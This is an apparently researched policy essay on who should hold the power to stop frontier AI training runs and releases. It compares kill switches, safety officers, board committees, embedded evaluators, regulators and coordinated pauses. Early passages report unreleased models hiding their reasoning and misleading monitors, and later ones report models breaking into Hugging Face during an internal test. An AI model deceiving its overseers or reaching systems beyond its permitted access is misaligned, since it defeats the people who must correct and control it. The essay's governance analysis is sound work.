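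Employees often know about a problem first. On November 24, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources, who described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Others favored keeping the strongest models for internal use, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

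The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most staff at two large companies think. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. But several employees feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety, and people with that fear are unlikely to stop work unless they have some protection.

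California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, forbids a developer to punish staff who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

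On an offshore oil rig, even a contractor's cook is allowed to stop a job. In California, SB 53's special whistleblower protection may not cover an engineer who builds training software, and a safety researcher who has seen a strange test score may not be able to name the specific danger the law requires. The law also protects people for reporting, not for halting a training run.

An AI company has practical reasons not to let every employee halt all work. Thousands of people work there, most of them can't judge a training run, and a single hostile or mistaken employee could stop it repeatedly. California's refinery rule suggests a compromise in which any employee could stop their own work and recommend a wider halt, and the company would have to record the recommendation even if it refused. This would give the people who spoke to Axios another place to take their doubts, although they might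 not trust it.

### The engineer on duty

Engineers have to watch a large training run at all hours because failed chips and software errors interrupt it. They are the closest equivalent to a reactor's control-room crew, and those at OpenAI now have better controls.

On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

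1. A researcher starts a job, such as a reinforcement learning run, and the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software asks Control Room if the job may continue.
4. If someone has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

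The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software reuses recent responses from Control Room instead of checking each time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request, much as a pressurized-water reactor's control rods drop if the current to their magnets is cut.

After a stop, the job can't get more output from the model through this system, but the rest of its code may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL adds that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order the stop, and that OpenAI has published no figures on how often this has happened or how many stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the engineers are using the control or only have access to it.

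A developer with a fast way to stop a system also needs to decide who must use it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts makes three teams responsible for pausing, whereas a nuclear plant always has one named supervisor in command of the control room.

The engineer on duty is well placed to stop a run because nobody else can act as quickly with as much knowledge of what the run normally looks like. But that engineer usually works for the team that wants the run to finish, and may not know about a related problem in another team's run. AI companies also have no equivalent of the license that lets a senior reactor operator overrule a manager with some confidence. A company could partly make up for the lack of a license by naming the person in charge of each shift and writing down which signs require a stop.

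### A named safety officer

A safety officer can look across every run and every model. Anthropic has had such an officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2024 version of the policy made this officer responsible for approving training and release decisions that depended on tests for dangerous abilities, and for telling the board about serious breaches.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the decision. If the group thinks a model is dangerous and the chief executive disagrees, the model can go ahead unless the board intervenes.

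A safety officer can take hours or days to reach a decision, which is too slow for a model that is already escaping its test environment. That is fast enough for a surprising test result, and the officer can ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar. The main weakness is that the chief executive usually hires the officer and sets their pay, so the officer can easily end up like the shift supervisor at Chernobyl, whose superior was directing the test.

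Large American banks face a similar conflict. Federal Reserve rules require the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report both to the chief executive and directly to the board's risk committee. An AI company could give its own risk officer the same two reporting lines and require the board's consent to dismiss that officer. These measures would not guarantee good judgment, and bank risk officers have missed plenty of bad risks, but they would make it harder to remove someone for saying no.

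A former OpenAI safety employee wants the industry to draw on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. These experts would have experience stopping work based on incomplete evidence, but they would need colleagues who understand the models.

### A board committee

A board committee can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI, for example, made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria (Tweakers, *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*).

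When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced broadened the power of the company's Safety and Security Committee to stop releases. The committee may halt a release even if the model is below every threshold in the company's safety policy. Of the powers described here, this one best suits unexplained behavior, because nobody has to prove that the model has crossed a threshold.

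The power covers only releases, however, and some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and halting a release has no effect on a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Directors also meet only occasionally and depend on managers to tell them what is happening. A committee can't respond to an alert at 3 a.m., but it can decide whether a model that has alarmed the staff should go back into training.

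Directors face pressure too. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode shows how quickly staff and investors can push a board to reverse a decision, though the board wasn't trying to halt a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would make board oversight of safety more common. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, use outside auditors and have a board committee oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it gives the government no penalty to impose if a committee fails to stop dangerous work.

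### An embedded evaluator

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A badly behaved model could cause harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the finished model can't reveal. Tests of the final version couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in because it happened earlier in development. Apollo tests models for a living and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies embedded evaluators, but the incident supports its argument.

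On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly say what kind of material Anthropic removed and dispute the reason.

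These terms let METR look and publish. Neither account mentions a power to halt training, internal use or a release. If METR's staff saw something alarming, they could warn Anthropic's managers and, if the managers ignored them, tell the public. Going public could put a lot of pressure on a listed company, but it works slowly, and redactions can weaken what METR publishes, as they weakened its 11-week study of Anthropic's research.

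METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Not owning shares gives them an advantage over employees who do.

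Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, as saying that six people can't audit a leading AI lab. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station at large banks, but Krell objects that banks get whole teams backed by decades of practice. Employee-level access also gives reviewers as much to read as an employee has, so much of the material will go unreviewed. The blogger thezvi welcomes the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but argues that neither company is providing the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

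There is a good case for letting evaluators stop work, because they can see inside the company but don't have to meet a launch date. But if they can halt a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a company that invites them in voluntarily may choose timid ones or give them less access. A limited power might avoid this. The evaluator could require a hold on a model's next stage until a named executive had answered the concern in writing. Under a similar rule in the nuclear post-trip review, one reviewer's disagreement keeps the plant shut until a committee has looked at it. An AI company would find a hold of a day or two much easier to accept than an open-ended veto.

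### A regulator

#### Europe

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest legal power to halt an AI model. Through its AI Office, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, request measures to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

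Those powers mainly concern models already on the market, so they give the Commission little direct control over a training run in California. The process also takes time, because the AI Office may first open a discussion with the developer, who may then offer commitments.

The Office can act only on what it knows. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers' duty to report serious incidents depends heavily on the definition of a serious incident, whose scope is legally uncertain. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and it hasn't said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. An unpredicted ability that has hurt nobody would be even harder to fit into the definition.

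#### The United States

No American law gives an agency a general power to stop a training run. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). A House draft bill from June would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, at $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines, and the largest developers would have to report critical safety incidents (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The draft would also prevent states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models.

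A stronger proposal would require CAISI to evaluate a model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under this proposal CAISI still couldn't block the release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a staff shortage at the agency would work in the developer's favor. This rule reverses the burden of proof that INPO asks of nuclear plants, because the developer can release a model that nobody has finished checking.

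The US government seems to hold back releases informally. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, think the government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. A commenter on their post objected that no law allows this and that passing one would take too long. Both could be right, because a company that depends on government goodwill may comply with a request it could legally refuse. But developers can't plan for unwritten criteria, and the public can't check them.

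State laws mostly require disclosure. ARI counts three states with laws on safety frameworks for frontier models. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Business Standard notes that neither law limits how quickly models can improve themselves. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

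#### Can a regulator be trusted with the switch?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator itself is the danger. He objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI systems behave but not about the officials who could shut them down. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules, because they can afford the lawyers, and smaller rivals to be shut out. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on the strongly partisan blog Freedom Bunker, reports his criticism. As the head of an AI company, Le Pogam has an interest in lighter rules, but unpublished criteria for blocking releases are a good reason to take his worry seriously.

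Regulators can also fail to use the power they have, as the NRC did when it dropped its order to shut down Davis-Besse. An AI regulator would know much less about the systems it oversees than the NRC knew about reactors. It would probably be better at checking that a company followed its own stopping rules, and at controlling restarts after serious incidents, than at deciding from outside when a strange result is reason to stop work.

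### The developers acting together

Anyone inside a company who might hold stop-work authority is affected by competition, because they know that rivals may carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains the problem with a standard example from game theory. Suppose two developers each have a risky project. Each project that continues adds $0.5 billion to each company's expected accident losses. A company that pauses alone loses $2 billion of business to its rival, while a joint pause costs each company $0.3 billion. The table gives each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

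| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: −0.3; B: −0.3 | A: −2.5; B: +1.5 |
| **A continues** | A: +1.5; B: −2.5 | A: −1; B: −1 |

A and B each do better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and lose $1 billion each, although pausing together would have cost them only $0.3 billion. A penalty of more than $1.8 billion for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both, but a $1 million fine would not change either one's decision.

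In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the proposed solution has five steps:

1. Developers or others evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyze the ability and put adequate precautions in place.
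5. The developers resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction. Developers could also agree among themselves to pause under set conditions, or hire the same auditor and agree that they would all pause if any of their models failed. In the strictest version, the law would require the evaluations and the pauses.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they make or sell, and a joint pause by AI companies could look like one. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of a private agreement.

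Step 3 has its own drawbacks. Telling rivals that a model can do something dangerous reveals that the ability is possible, and perhaps how to get it. The notice would have to describe the danger without the method, which may not be enough for other developers to know which of their projects to pause. The scheme also starts when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, so developers who wanted to cover surprises would need to add a trigger based on forecasts.

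AI companies currently have no agreement to pause together. The closest they have come is the July staff letter on slowing AI development, whose 1,386 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, according to Infobae. Reports of the White House accord describe what each company should do about its own models and mention no promise of a joint pause.

### The two proposals of November 30

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published different answers to the competition problem on the same day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to give the power to an agency, while Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for the companies to adopt shared limits.

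Two of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's essay would let the government halt work. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his proposal that the government be able to block both commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. These decisions would have to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would carry out the tests. The fifth principle would allow a block if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

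The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants Congress to write his 60- to 90-day waiting period into law. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend it. If each model must wait before helping to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow up to 26. A waiting period limits the number of rounds but not how much a model gains in each.

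In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. They would measure progress partly by perplexity. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

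| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What developers could have to stop | Release, internal use or training | Progress past a capability threshold |
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outpace safeguards | Safeguards not demonstrated for the next threshold |
| Who decides | Government, under a defined process | Nobody named |
| Fixed delay | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build successors | None |
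| Penalty for continuing | Legal, but not specified | None named |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little far, since OpenAI has halted its own work this year and says doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But in the two-company example, both companies continue if there is no penalty for breaking the limit.

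Others also think Amodei's plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in the plan would prevent AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection is strongest for unexplained behavior, where even the developer can't estimate the risk. A fixed waiting period avoids part of this problem because it applies without anyone having to judge the model.

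Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei rejects a full pause.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law based on it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have backed would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. An unexplained result would almost never meet that condition, which is narrower than the offshore stop-work rule because that rule doesn't require the harm to be close in time. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities, and lawmakers can test that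 promise by introducing a bill that contains those principles.

Such a bill would be hard to enact even after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto new AI rules and that supporters would need enough votes to override the veto.

### Separating the power to stop from the power to restart

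Several industries let many people stop work but only a few restart it. On an offshore platform, anyone can stop work, but one person decides when it resumes. AI developers have a similar reason to divide the decision, because of the costs involved. If a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, and the accident would cost $10 billion, as in the earlier examples, each hour of a pause costs $300,000, or 0.003% of the cost of the accident.

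| Length of halt | Cost | Chance of disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0.3 million | About 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 day | $7.2 million | About 1 in 1,400 |
| 14 days | $101 million | About 1 in 100 |

These figures leave out lost business and the risk from rivals, which would matter more for a long halt. An engineer can reasonably stop a run for an hour over a puzzling reading, but someone with more information should decide whether to keep it stopped for the next two weeks. The run should stay stopped until that person decides. If it restarted automatically after an hour, an absent manager could approve the restart by doing nothing.

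Someone other than the manager whose deadline the halt has delayed should usually approve the restart. For a minor stop with a confirmed cause, the engineer who halted the job can fix the problem, record what happened and restart the job. If nobody has found the cause, the safety officer could decide after hearing from the person who called the stop, just as crane operators and signal persons must agree before a lift continues. For a serious incident, or a disagreement between the safety officer and the chief executive, the board committee could decide after an embedded evaluator has reviewed the evidence. After the worst incidents, a regulator could take over, as the NRC does.

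If splitting the powers meant that every stop led to a long review by strangers, engineers would avoid calling one, like the Canadian workers who avoided formal stop-work schemes because of the bureaucracy. The company could limit this by setting a deadline for the review and making the safety officer, rather than the engineer, responsible for the paperwork. The reviewer should have to give an answer by the deadline, but that answer can be to keep the run off.
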